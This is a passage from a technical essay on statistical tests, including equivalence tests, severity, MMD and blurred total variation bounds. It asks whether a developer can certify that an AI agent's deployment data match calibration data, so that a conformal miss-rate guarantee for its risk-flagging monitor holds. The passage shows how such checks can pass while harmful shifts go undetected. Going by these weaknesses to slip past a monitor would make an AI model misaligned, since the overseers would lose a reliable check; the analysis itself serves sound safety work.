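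It is also easy to report power selectively. Greenland was a statistical expert for the plaintiffs in litigation over whether gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, increases the risk of suicidal behaviour. The defence's expert reported 80% power to detect a relative risk of 3.18, using a background rate of 0.22% from trials of all epilepsy drugs. In the gabapentin trials, the rate among patients on a placebo was 0.05%, a single case among 2,029. Greenland says that the expert chose the desired power first and calculated the 3.18 from it. For a doubling of the risk, power was below 25% with the 0.22% rate and below 10% with the 0.05% rate. A safety case could be similarly selective if it reported the 87% power against 5% payments and omitted the 25% power against 2%.

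Greenland would use power only to plan studies, and would report a p-value for the alternative hypothesis as well as for the null. If 126 of the new commands contact a server, the p-value is 7% for no change and about 57% for the rise expected if 2% of the commands were payments. The data fit that rise much better than they fit no change.

A high p-value supports the null hypothesis less than it seems to. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that p-values can be evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. If P = Q, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 90% is no more typical of matching distributions than 30%. If exactly 100 commands in each sample contacted a server, the p-value would be 100%, but the data would favour no shift over 2% payments by only slightly more than 2 to 1.

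### Severity

*Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, defends a careful version of the argument from power. Mayo starts from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who wrote in 1988 that concluding "no difference" from a non-significant result is always strictly invalid. He proposed instead deciding in advance how large a difference is negligible and collecting enough data for high power against it. A non-significant result would then justify concluding that the true difference is no larger than that. On this reading, Greenland's trial supports the claim that the treatment less than doubles the risk, but not the claim that it has no effect, so the counts do not contradict the argument.

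Hoenig and Heisey had already objected that Cohen's rule ignores what the experiment found, so its conclusion is equally strong whether the result is near the threshold or far from it. Mayo's own measure, severity, corrects this by using the observed result instead of the threshold. A pass is good evidence that a difference is below some value if a difference that large would very probably have produced a larger gap than the one observed.

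If payments made up 2% of actions, the share of commands contacting a server would rise by 1.8 points. The claim that the share has risen by less than this has a severity of about 95% if 95 of the new commands contact a server, and about 28% if 126 do. Power is 25% in both cases. With 126, the smallest rise that the developer can rule out with 95% severity is about 5 points, so payments could make up as much as 5.6% of actions, which would raise the miss rate to more than 10%.

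Mayo notes that high power is a cautious substitute for severity. If a test has high power against some difference, every pass gives the claim that the true difference is smaller a severity at least as high as that power. But a low-power test can also produce a severe result, as with the 95 commands, so a developer who reports only power may understate the evidence.

Confidence intervals, which Hoenig and Heisey recommend instead of power, give the same 5-point bound. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) uses an interval to criticise a study that concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent further middle-ear infections. The study's 95% interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18 percentage points.

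Severity requires no starting probability, which is an advantage when a developer and a regulator disagree about how likely a shift was. However, it does not measure how probable a claim is. A developer can use it to support the claim that "this share has risen by less than 5 points", but concluding that there is "probably" no harmful shift, as the argument does, requires a starting probability. Severity also applies only to the quantity the developer measured. To get from the share of commands contacting a server to the miss rate, the developer still has to assume that any harmful shift would have changed that share.

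### Samples large enough to reject almost anything

With enough data, a test will reject because of differences that do not matter. Liu and Gandy call it well known that, in practice, the hypothesis of exact equality is always rejected eventually as data accumulates. Two real sources of data are hardly ever identical. In 2018, for example, John Zech and colleagues reported that neural networks could identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from. A two-sample test based on such a network would distinguish the hospitals even if a diagnostic model worked equally well in both. The KS tests that rejected nearly all the unaltered blocks of shopping data are another example.

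Suppose payments make up a third of 1% of the agent's actions. The miss rate is then 5.3%, which the agent's owners can accept, and the share of commands that contact a server rises from 10% to 10.3%. With 1,000 actions in each sample, the test rejects about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had changed. With 100,000 it rejects about 60% of the time, and with a million practically always. The deployment distribution is the same in all three cases, so the result depends mostly on sample size. With a million actions in each sample, the test would also always reject if payments made up 2% of actions, so a rejection would not help the developer tell an acceptable shift from an unacceptable one.

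Hoenig and Heisey use this problem to argue against the rule that two conditions are equivalent if a test has enough power to detect an important difference and does not reject. With 1,000 actions a side, the test does not reject if the observed gap is up to 2.7 points, but with 100,000 the gap must be less than 0.3. More data should make it easier to show that a difference is small, but this rule requires a smaller observed gap as the sample grows. A developer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to stop collecting data as soon as the test reaches the required power.

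A pass on a very large sample is strong evidence that the measured difference is small. But a test on a sample that large is unlikely to pass unless the distributions are almost identical, and the guarantee does not require them to be that close.

### Relying on the guarantee only after a pass

A test can also distort the result it is meant to protect if researchers use that result only when the test passes. Economists have studied this problem in research on policy effects, where a common method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. The method assumes that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Researchers often support this assumption by testing whether the trends already differed before the policy began. As with P = Q, the main support for the assumption may be a test that found no difference.

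Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, warns that such tests may have low power and that acting on them can increase the bias they are meant to prevent. He found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted this kind of comparison, 12 of which met his criteria and had usable data. For each of the 12, he simulated data in which the two groups drifted apart at a constant rate that the usual test would detect half the time. For the worst-affected paper, a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect 24% of the time. Roth's results put this at 13% among the simulations for the same paper that passed the test.

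The results that passed the test were more biased because they were not a random selection. Researchers measure the differences between groups before and after a policy relative to the same reference period, so chance errors in that period affect both. When the groups are drifting apart, the test tends to pass if chance errors hide the drift before the policy, and the same errors then exaggerate the policy's apparent effect. This selection increased the bias from the drift by as much as 103% in the first period after the policy and as much as 48% in the average over all periods after it. It increased the bias in that average in ten of the 12 papers and reduced it in the other two.

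Roth warns that these figures apply to straight-line drifts. His sample may also contain unusually many weak tests, since journals may prefer papers whose tests pass. If the trends are parallel, keeping only the results that pass the test does not bias the estimate.

A similar selection can affect a conformal guarantee if the developer uses the same 1,000 labelled actions to set the threshold and to run the two-sample test. The 5% miss rate is an average over all possible calibration samples, and relying on the guarantee only after a pass excludes the samples that fail. If P = Q, the test passes at least 95% of the time, so the miss rate after a pass is at most 5%/0.95, or about 5.3%. If P and Q differ, the test is more likely to pass when the calibration sample resembles the deployment sample, which could move the miss rate in either direction. The developer can avoid the problem by running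 the test on old logs not used to set the threshold and on deployment actions independent of the ones the guarantee will cover. A pass then does not change the miss rate for a given Q.

Even without this distortion, screening with a weak test achieves little. Roth shows that if a journal publishes only studies that pass the test, the share of biased studies hardly falls when nearly all studies are biased to begin with or the test has little power. Suppose the agent's developer has many customers, and payments make up 2% of actions for half of them. The average miss rate is 5.95%. If the developer tests each customer with 1,000 actions per sample and lets the agent act alone only where the test passes, the average miss rate among those customers is 5.84%. With 4,700 actions per sample, it is 5.33%. Roth advises economists to check their tests' power against the violations that would matter,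 and to use what they know about the setting to judge how trends might differ. The agent's developer could start by finding out which customers have connected a payment service.

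## Equivalence tests, which start from the assumption of a difference

A developer with too little data usually passes an ordinary two-sample test. An equivalence test reverses this default by starting from the assumption that P and Q differ. Let D(P, Q) be some measure of the distance between the two distributions, and let theta be the equivalence margin, the distance at or above which they no longer count as close enough. The hypotheses are then

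- null hypothesis: D(P, Q) ≥ theta
- alternative hypothesis: D(P, Q) < theta

An equivalence test therefore passes when it rejects its null hypothesis, whereas an ordinary test passes when it doesn't. In an equivalence test, the significance level s limits the probability of declaring two distributions close when they are not, rather than the probability of a false alarm, as it does in an ordinary test.

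Liu and Gandy distinguish equivalence tests from robust tests, which also use a margin but have the null hypothesis that D(P, Q) ≤ theta. A robust test makes a good alarm because large samples alone do not make it reject over a trivial difference. But a developer who passes a robust test has again only failed to find evidence of a difference, this time a large one.

When data are scarce, neither kind of test rejects. Suppose 10% of commands contacted an outside server in calibration, and the margin is 2 percentage points. With 1,000 actions in each sample, the new sample's share is one point higher. A robust test at s = 5% would reject only if the observed gap were above about 4.2 points, and an equivalence test would not reject even if it were zero. Neither test rejects here because the data are compatible with a true difference either smaller or larger than the margin.

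### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test comes from drug research, where a company that wants to sell a copy of a medicine has to show that about as much of the drug reaches the blood as with the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) set out the procedure and compared it with the method then in common use. The procedure has three steps when applied to the share of commands that contact a server.

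1. Test the hypothesis that the share has risen by theta or more. At s = 5%, reject it if the observed change is at least 1.645 standard errors below theta.
2. Test the hypothesis that the share has fallen by theta or more. Reject it if the observed change is at least 1.645 standard errors above −theta.
3. Conclude that the shares are equivalent only if both tests reject.

The developer does not need to correct for running two tests. If the share has really risen by theta or more, the developer can reach the wrong conclusion only if the first test rejects by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same is true of the second test if the share has fallen by that much.

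The procedure gives the same answer as a check on a confidence interval. The developer computes the 90% confidence interval for the change in the share and concludes equivalence if the whole interval lies between −theta and theta. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.

Suppose P and Q are the same, and 10% of commands contact a server in both. With 1,000 actions on each side, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 1.34 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 2.2 points. Even if each sample contained exactly 100 such commands, the interval would run from −2.2 to 2.2 points and extend past the 2-point margin at both ends. The test can pass only if the two sample shares are almost identical and both fall near 8%, where the standard error is smaller. This happens less than once in 10,000 attempts.

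If P = Q and both shares are p, the number of cases that gives 80% power is, on each side, approximately

8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / theta²,

where 8.56 is (1.645 + 1.282)². For p = 10% and a margin of 2 points, this is about 3,850. More data are necessary if there is a small, acceptable shift. If payments make up 1% of actions, the share rises by 0.9 points, which is within the margin. With 3,850 actions on each side, the test then passes only 47% of the time, and 80% power takes about 9,600.

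An ordinary test with 80% power to detect a 2-point rise needs almost the same number, about 3,840. But a pass on the equivalence test is better evidence. The probability of a pass is 80% if nothing has changed and at most 5% if the share has moved by 2 points, so a pass favours "no shift" over that shift by at least 16 to 1. The ratio for a pass on the ordinary test is 4.75 to 1.

Schuirmann criticised an older method that he called the power approach, and Hoenig and Heisey also rejected it. The method is to declare equivalence if an ordinary test has enough power, usually an estimated 80%, and does not reject the hypothesis of no difference. The table compares the observed gaps that an ordinary test and an equivalence test allow, again with a 2-point margin and shares near 10%.

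| Actions on each side | Ordinary test passes if the gap is below | Equivalence test passes if the gap is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | no gap is small enough |
| 3,850 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |

With more data, a larger observed gap can pass the equivalence test, because the developer can be surer that the true gap is not much bigger than the observed one.

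The power approach also fails to control the probability of wrongly declaring equivalence. Schuirmann calculated that this probability could reach 6.0% in a study of about 12 people and 9.6% in one with 40 degrees of freedom. He also found that its maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. Many users believed it was 5%, because that was the significance level of the ordinary test used in the procedure.

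Drug studies use far fewer than 3,850 people. Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014) write in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* that the two one-sided tests are the most common approach and that the typical study has fewer than 60 subjects. In the design they consider, each subject takes both products, so most of the variation between people cancels out. The developer has no such pairs, so only a large sample can average out the variation. A yes-or-no feature with a frequency of 10%, for example, has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, fifteen times the margin.

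### Kernel equivalence tests

Two distributions can agree on one share and still differ in other ways, so Liu and Gandy use MMD, which compares whole cases, as the distance D. They propose two ways to decide whether an estimated MMD is far enough below theta.

The first uses a normal approximation and generalises Chen and colleagues' 2023 test for samples of equal size. If P and Q differ, the estimate of MMD² is approximately normal in large samples. The developer estimates its standard error by leaving out one case at a time, and rejects the null hypothesis at s = 5% if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors below theta².

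This approximation fails when P and Q are almost the same. Liu and Gandy's estimate of MMD² can't be negative, so when the true value is near zero, the estimate's distribution is too skewed for a bell curve to fit. If theta is small, this happens for distributions exactly at the margin, where the error rate matters most. The estimated standard error can also be too low, which makes wrong conclusions of equivalence even more frequent.

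The second version avoids the normal approximation by using the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Write P_n for the old sample and Q_m for the new one, each treated as a distribution that gives equal probability to all of its cases. Then

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, P_n) + MMD(P_n, Q_m) + MMD(Q_m, Q).

The developer can compute the middle term. The other two are sampling errors, the distances between each sample and the distribution it came from. If the true distance is at least theta, the shortfall theta − MMD(P_n, Q_m) can't be larger than the sum of the two sampling errors. The developer can estimate how large that sum is likely to be by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing ones.

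1. Compute the shortfall, theta minus the MMD between the two samples.
2. Draw n cases from the old sample with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Compute the MMD between this resample and the old sample. Do the same with m cases from the new sample, and add the two results.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and find the 95th percentile of the sums.
4. Conclude that MMD(P, Q) is below theta if the shortfall is larger than this percentile.

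With theta = 0.10, an observed MMD of 0.03 and a 95th percentile of 0.05, the test passes because the observed MMD is 0.07 below theta, which is more than 0.05. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which both sampling errors reduce the observed distance by their full size. This rarely happens, so this version has less power than the normal one.

Liu and Gandy compared the versions in simulations with a 5% significance level. In the simplest, both distributions were bell curves with the same width and different averages. Most of the simulations used the kernel Stein discrepancy, a distance related to MMD that requires a formula for one of the distributions instead of a sample from it. When the true distance equaled the margin, the normal version declared equivalence too often, even with moderately large samples, and the problem was worst for small margins. The bootstrap version stayed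 within the 5% limit but had lower power. They drew the same conclusion when they repeated one experiment with MMD.

Another experiment resembles the payment example. The calibration distribution consisted of 784-pixel images of handwritten ones, and the deployment distribution mixed in a fraction epsilon of handwritten threes. The normal version again exceeded its nominal error rate. The bootstrap version did not, and it nearly always passed when there were no threes. Each simulation had only 100 repetitions, so a test with a true error rate of 5% could easily have shown anything from 1% to 10%. One hundred repetitions are enough to detect a large excess but not to confirm that the bootstrap's rate is exactly right.

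The theorems behind both versions are asymptotic. They describe what happens as the samples grow without limit, and their guarantees can be badly wrong for an actual sample. Suppose that, as in the strict variant, a new kind of action makes up 1 in 10,000 deployed actions, and that the two one-sided tests use a margin of 1 in 10,000 on its share. The null hypothesis is true, so the test should pass at most 5% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 deployed actions has a 90.5% chance of containing none of the new kind. Both observed shares are then zero, so the estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point inside the margin. The test therefore passes about 90% of the time. An exact calculation shows that zero occurrences in 1,000 actions are compatible, at the 5% level, with any share up to 0.3%, which is thirty times the margin.

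Liu and Gandy's guarantees are also pointwise. For any fixed pair of distributions at least theta apart, the error rate eventually falls to s or below, but the sample size this takes can depend on the pair. A developer with 1,000 actions does not know which pair they have, so they cannot tell whether 1,000 is enough. A uniform guarantee would limit the error rate for all pairs at once. Liu and Gandy call this more desirable, but note that most work on equivalence testing, including theirs, proves only pointwise guarantees. Certificates that hold for every pair at every sample size exist only for some measures of distance.

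### Where the margin comes from

Liu and Gandy show how to compute the margin, theta, from the data. The developer decides how often the test should pass if P = Q, say 80% of the time, and adds the 95th and 80th percentiles of the summed sampling errors. This makes the margin wide enough for the test to have the desired power. For MMD it was wider than necessary, since the test passed almost every time in the experiments. Liu and Gandy report that choosing a margin from the desired power is common in psychology.

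A margin chosen this way depends on how much data the developer collected. For the share of commands that contact a server, 80% power requires a margin of 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 actions on each side, and 12.4 points with 100. If the true change were just inside the margin and payments had caused it, the miss rate would be about 9% with the narrower margin and 18% with the wider one. Both tests could pass and correctly show that the change was within their margins, but the developer who collected less data would have an easier standard to meet.

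Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because the sampling errors shrink toward zero as data accumulate, and so does a margin computed from them. Liu and Gandy prove that any fixed difference between P and Q, however harmless, eventually makes the test fail to establish equivalence. This brings back the main fault of ordinary tests on large samples, which equivalence testing was meant to remove.

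A safety argument needs a margin that the developer fixed before seeing the data and derived from the harm they can accept. Schuirmann insisted that the limits be set by experts in medicine and drug science, "not by the statistician!" For the agent, the developer starts from the highest acceptable miss rate. If the feared shift is the arrival of payments, each percentage point of payments adds 0.95 points to the miss rate and 0.9 points to the share of commands that contact a server. The table converts between these two increases and gives the sample size for 80% power when P = Q.

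| Highest acceptable miss rate | Margin on the share of commands that contact a server | Actions on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.47 points | 69,000 |
| 6% | 0.95 points | 17,200 |
| 7% | 1.9 points | 4,300 |
| 10% | 4.7 points | 690 |

In the strict variant, ruling out a doubling of the miss rate this way would take about 190 million actions on each side. The conversion also holds only for payments, because other harmful shifts might leave the share unchanged.

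Economists have faced the same question about parallel trends, the assumption behind the policy studies that Roth examined. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Nothing to see here?*, counted 293 papers in leading economics and finance journals between 2013 and 2017 that tested it, usually with "no violation" as the null hypothesis. They object that these tests limit the wrong error. At the conventional 5% level and 80% power, a test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a violation that matters. Limiting the second error to 5% would require 95% power, but they cite an estimate that the median power of economic studies is 18%.

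Bilinski and Hatfield instead measure the violation by its effect on the final result. Suppose two groups drift apart by 0.5 percentage points a year, and a study covers four years before a policy and four after. The average year after the policy comes four years later than the average year before it, so ignoring the drift changes the estimated effect by 2 points. A researcher who can accept an error of 1 point therefore has to rule out a drift of 0.25 points a year or more. Bilinski and Hatfield recommend reporting the estimate that allows for drift and testing whether it is close enough to the one that ignores drift. They applied this to four published papers on a rule that extended American parents' health insurance to their adult children. The results changed substantially for one paper, and Bilinski and Hatfield suggest that the rule may have raised coverage by less than researchers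 had thought.

They also list ten kinds of test that researchers use to check assumptions, and mark whether each measures violations on the scale of the final result. The test of parallel trends does. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does not, so a developer who knows that two distributions of command length differ by less than 0.02 cannot infer from this how many more labels the prediction sets will miss.

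Passing an equivalence test also does not by itself guarantee the result that depends on it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a 2022 review of this literature, calls the reversed tests an improvement because they have power against large violations by design, but notes that they do not guarantee that the confidence interval for the policy's effect is valid. A developer can connect a pass to a conformal guarantee if D limits the change in the miss rate, as the Kolmogorov distance between the scores of correct labels does. After a pass with that distance, either the average miss rate is at most alpha + theta or the test has made an error that it makes at most 5% of the time. However, computing those scores requires labels from deployment.

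The connection also needs an assumption about time. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) replaces the assumption of exact parallel trends with an explicit one about how to extrapolate from before the policy to after it. The agent's developer also extrapolates, from a sample of deployed actions to actions the agent has not yet taken.

### Why a small MMD does not limit the miss rate

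MMD can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's averages under P and Q, among functions with norm at most 1 in a space determined by the kernel. The norm measures a function's size and roughness. If a function in that space has norm c, its averages under P and Q differ by at most c × MMD(P, Q). This bound does not cover functions outside the space.

The miss rate is also the average of a function that is 1 when the correct label scores above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This function jumps at the threshold, and the usual kernels produce only smooth functions, so it has no finite norm. Therefore no value of c turns a limit on MMD into a limit on the miss rate.

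A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose reviewers have labelled the new actions, so the developer can compare the scores of correct labels directly, using the kernel exp(−d²/0.04). In calibration, 10% of actions have a correct label that scores 0.89, just below the threshold of 0.90. In deployment, the same labels score 0.91, and nothing else has changed. The miss rate rises from 5% to 15%, but the MMD is only

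0.1 × √(2 − 2 exp(−0.02²/0.04)) = 0.014.

If 10% of scores had instead moved from 0.10 to 0.30, the MMD would have been 0.11, eight times as large, but the miss rate would not have changed. Moving the scores from 0.8999 to 0.9001 would again triple the miss rate, with an MMD of about 0.00014.

Without labels, neither an equivalence test nor an ordinary one can detect a change that affects only how inputs are labeled. After the risk policy is rewritten, the MMD between old and new commands is exactly zero, so an equivalence test would correctly find the commands equivalent.

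Even a completely new kind of action may produce only a small MMD if it is rare. When a fraction epsilon of deployed actions are new and the rest follow P, the MMD between deployment and P is epsilon times the MMD between the new actions and P, which is at most √2 for a kernel with values between 0 and 1. If the new actions are payments and make up 5% of the total, the MMD is at most about 0.07, however unusual the payments are.

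That is too small for the bootstrap test to rule out with 1,000 actions on each side. Suppose two random actions have an average similarity of 0.42 and each action has a similarity of 1 to itself. Each sample is then typically about √(0.58/1,000), or 0.024, from its source, and two samples from the same source are typically 0.034 apart. The margin has to be about 0.034 + 2 × 0.024, or roughly 0.08, to give even a 50% chance of passing when P = Q. With that margin, a deployment in which 5% of actions are payments would count as equivalent to calibration, although its miss rate would be 9.8%.

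A developer can derive the limit theta by making two further assumptions. If labels depend on inputs as they did in calibration, and the probability of a miss varies smoothly enough with the features to have norm at most c, then the miss rate changes by at most c × MMD. A developer who can tolerate a rise of 1 percentage point would set theta = 0.01/c. If the prediction sets never miss on some commands and always miss on others very unlike them, c must be at least 0.7, so theta can be at most 0.014. The bootstrap test would then need more than 30,000 actions on each side to have an even chance of passing when P = Q. The true c is probably much larger, and the developer would have to justify any value they chose.

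### The objection that margins are arbitrary

In *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) argue that researchers should start from the hypothesis that their data are inconsistent with a valid study design. A balance test, for example, checks whether the people affected by some event resembled the others beforehand. Hartman and Hidalgo also answer an objection that political scientists met when they wanted to reverse their tests in this way, which is that nobody can say how large a difference can be and still count as "close enough".

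Hartman and Hidalgo discuss a study of Los Angeles voters whose polling places the county had moved. Before the move, these voters lived an average of 60 yards further from their polling place than the comparison group. The sample was so large that an ordinary test found this difference highly significant, which would count against the design. Hartman and Hidalgo set a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, or 98 yards, and the difference easily passed the equivalence test. They also report that some published natural experiments pass ordinary balance tests but fail equivalence tests.

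They give three replies to the objection that the margin is arbitrary. The first, from the political scientist Carlisle Rainey, is that changing the margin changes the claim. A developer who shows that a share has moved by less than 5 points has made a weaker claim than one who shows that it has moved by less than 1, and any reader can see the difference. An ordinary test also has a margin, but it is implicit in the sample size. With 1,000 actions on each side, the test passes for any gap up to 2.6 points, a limit nobody chose for its effect on the miss rate.

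A second reply, from Justin Gross, is that having to defend a margin makes researchers use what they know about the subject. For the agent, this means working out which new actions would be harmful and how often the prediction sets would miss them.

Borrowing a default margin avoids this work but can allow large shifts. When researchers have no better basis, Hartman and Hidalgo suggest a margin of 0.36 standard deviations, though they stress that it does not guarantee any limit on bias. For a feature with a frequency of 10%, that is 10.8 points. Payments could make up almost 12% of actions, with a miss rate above 16%, and still be within the margin. If P = Q, the test would almost always pass with 1,000 actions on each side, so the developer would not see failures that might warn them the margin was far too wide.

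The third reply is to report the smallest margin with which the test would have passed, which does not depend on the margin the researcher chose. Hartman and Hidalgo, who call this the equivalence confidence interval, report 61 yards for the Los Angeles voters and leave it to experts on voting to debate whether that distance matters. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 old commands contact a server. By the two one-sided tests, the smallest margin is about 2.7 points if 95 of the new commands do and 4.9 points if 126 do. If payments are the only concern, these margins correspond to miss rates of up to 7.8% and 10.2%. Someone still has to decide whether 7.8% is acceptable, and a developer who decides after seeing the number may be tempted to accept whatever it is.

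Hartman and Hidalgo acknowledge that narrow margins need a lot of data. They prefer an alternative to the two one-sided tests that has more power in small samples, but the choice of test can help only a little. With 1,000 actions on each side and a 2-point margin, their preferred test would pass if the two counts of commands differed by at most two. This would happen about 15% of the time if P = Q and about 5% of the time if the true difference equalled the margin, so a pass would favour "no shift" over a shift of that size by only 3 to 1.

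An equivalence claim that requires every feature to pass is harder to establish when there are more features. In ordinary tests, correcting for the number of features makes each test less likely to reject, which Hartman and Hidalgo note would make it easier for a researcher who hopes to pass. In equivalence tests, the probability of wrongly making the claim stays at or below s without any correction, but the power falls. With ten independent features and 3,850 actions on each side, each feature passes 80% of the time if P = Q, but all ten pass only 11% of the time. Raising the chance that all ten pass to 80% would take about 7,000 actions on each side.

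## How far closeness can be certified without assumptions

The miss rate in deployment is at most alpha plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so an upper limit on that distance would give the developer an upper limit on the miss rate. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) starts from the same inequality but describes the distance as impractical to estimate without the probability densities of P and Q. Hore and Barber prove the stronger result that, for continuous data, no method can put a useful upper limit on this distance without assumptions about P and Q.

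### The impossibility theorem

An upper confidence bound is a number U, computed from the two samples, that is at least as large as the true distance between P and Q with probability at least 1 − s. It is assumption-free if this holds for every P, every Q and every sample size. A developer could use such a bound as an equivalence test by declaring P and Q close whenever U is below theta, and would wrongly declare them close with probability at most s.

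The theorem covers any pair of distributions P and Q for which no single value has positive probability under both, which includes all continuous data. For any such pair, every assumption-free upper bound on the total variation distance equals 1, the largest possible value, with probability at least 1 − s. This holds for a single feature, for samples of any size, and even when P and Q are identical. With s = 0.05, a developer could do just as well by ignoring the data and reporting a distance of 1 with 95% probability and 0 otherwise. An equivalence test based on an assumption-free bound would pass at most 5% of the time when P = Q.

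The proof replaces P with a distribution that is completely different but produces almost the same samples.

1. Draw a very long list of values from P, say a billion, and let P′ be the distribution that picks one entry of the list at random.
2. The event "the value is on the list" has probability 1 under P′ and 0 under Q. The total variation distance between P′ and Q is therefore 1.
3. An assumption-free bound has to work for P′ and Q too, so it must equal 1 at least 95% of the time when the old sample comes from P′.
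4. A sample of 1,000 from P′ differs from a sample of 1,000 from P only if it contains the same list entry twice. The chance of this is at most 1,000 × 999/(2 × 1,000,000,000), or about 0.05%.
5. The bound must therefore equal 1 at least 94.95% of the time when the old sample comes from P. A longer list makes the missing 0.05% as small as we like.

Samples without repeated values cannot rule out that P and Q have no overlap at all. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so repeats are possible, but this hardly helps. If a feature were equally likely to take any of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, two samples of 1,000 would have only about a 0.05% chance of containing a repeat.

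The problem also affects estimates of the distribution itself. Devroye and Györfi (2002) restate their 1990 theorem that, for any method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution from which the estimate stays more than 1/4 away in total variation distance at every sample size.

### Why a difference is easier to show

The developer can get a lower bound on the distance from a single event picked in advance, because the distance is at least as large as the difference between the event's probabilities under P and Q. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 old commands contact an outside server and 190 of the new ones do, as we would expect if payments made up 10% of deployed actions. The gap is 9 percentage points. For any P and Q, the chance that the observed gap exceeds the true one by more than 5.5 points is at most 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the distance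 is at least 3.5%.

An upper bound has to hold for every event, including ones nobody has thought of. An input being on the list in the proof is such an event, and the developer would have to know the list's billion entries to test for it.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in other problems, such as estimating the number of peaks in a density. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but cannot generally give an upper limit. To get the lower limit, Donoho considers all distributions close enough to the sample to be plausible and takes the smallest number of peaks among them. There is no largest number, because adding thousands of tiny peaks to a density barely affects the samples it produces.

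### Blurred total variation distance

Hore and Barber's solution is to compare P and Q at a limited resolution. They add the same kind of random noise to the cases from both sources and then measure the total variation distance between the noisy versions. For noise of width h, the blurred distance is

TV_h(P, Q) = TV(x + hξ, y + hξ′),

where x is a case from P, y is a case from Q, and ξ and ξ′ are independent draws of noise, typically from a standard normal distribution. It is the largest difference in the probability of any event for an observer who sees only the noisy values.

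Noise cannot create a difference between two distributions, so the blurred distance is never larger than the original. It approaches the original as h shrinks to zero, and it approaches zero as h grows. Hore and Barber illustrate this with two normal distributions that have a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1 and −1. The total variation distance between the distributions is 0.68, which noise reduces to 0.52 at h = 1 and 0.25 at h = 3.

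To estimate the blurred distance, the developer replaces every case with a small bell curve of width h, averages the curves within each sample, and takes half the area between the two averages. Writing P_n and Q_m for the two samples, as before, the upper bound is

U = TV_h(P_n, Q_m) + √((ln(1/s)/2) × (1/n + 1/m)).

This works for two reasons, neither of which depends on the form of P or Q. First, chance variation makes two samples look further apart on average than their sources are, so the expected value of the first term is at least the true blurred distance. Second, replacing one case changes the first term by at most 1/n or 1/m, which limits how often it can fall far below its expected value.

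With 1,000 cases on each side and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.055, which already exceeds the permitted miss rate of 5%. The developer could at best show that the miss rate is below about 10.5%. Reducing the second term to 0.01 takes about 30,000 cases on each side. In the strict variant of the example, reducing it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 300 million per side.

The first term is not zero either, even when P = Q. If both samples come from the same normal distribution and h is a tenth of its standard deviation, the first term is typically about 0.06 with 1,000 cases, which makes U about 0.12. Noise as wide as the standard deviation would lower U to about 0.07, but it would also hide more of any difference between P and Q.

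The formula is valid only if the developer chooses h without looking at the data. Hore and Barber offer a version that holds for all widths h at once, which raises the second term from 0.055 to about 0.10 in this example. Alternatively, the developer can choose h on half of the data and compute the bound on the other half, which raises the second term to 0.077. One of Hore and Barber's suggestions for choosing h is to pool the samples, split them at random, and pick the smallest h for which the bound between the two random halves is below a chosen tolerance. This finds an h at which the data can support a certificate, but like an equivalence margin computed from the sample size, it ignores which differences would be harmful.

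### Many dimensions

Blurring works poorly when each case has many features, because the cases are so far apart that their small bell curves hardly overlap. The two samples then look completely different even if they came from the same source. Hore and Barber prove that a better estimator would not solve this problem. If the distributions spread fairly evenly over a ball of radius 1 and h is too small, every assumption-free upper bound on the blurred distance is close to 1 with probability of nearly 1 − s or more.

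The minimum noise width depends on the number of features. Ignoring the theorem's constants, the limit for samples of 1,000 is about a millionth of the radius with one feature, 0.08 with ten and 0.38 with several hundred. Very wide noise makes the problem trivial. If h is 10, the blurred distance between any two distributions in the ball is at most 0.08, even if they have no overlap, so a developer could report that bound without collecting any data. The range of widths between these extremes gets much narrower as the number of features grows.

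Real data may have fewer effective dimensions than features. If all the cases from both sources lie in a flat subspace with k dimensions, the blurred distance is the same as it would be with only k features. If they lie near such a subspace, the two values differ by at most the sum of the old and new cases' average distances from it, divided by about 2.5h. The developer doesn't need to know k, because the bound is valid whatever k is, though it is close to 1 if k is too large. Hore and Barber leave open whether the result extends to curved surfaces, which may well describe the features inside a neural network better.

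They illustrate the effect with a simulation in 20 dimensions, with 200 cases from each source. The two sources, P and Q, can differ only in their averages in the first dimension. The other 19 dimensions have identical distributions in both. When those 19 barely varied, the estimated blurred distance clearly separated large differences from small ones. When they varied about as much as the first dimension, the estimates were nearly the same whether or not P and Q differed. This variation affected only the estimates from the 200 cases, not the true blurred distance, because the other 19 dimensions are independent of the first and identically distributed in both sources.

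### Certificates about learned features

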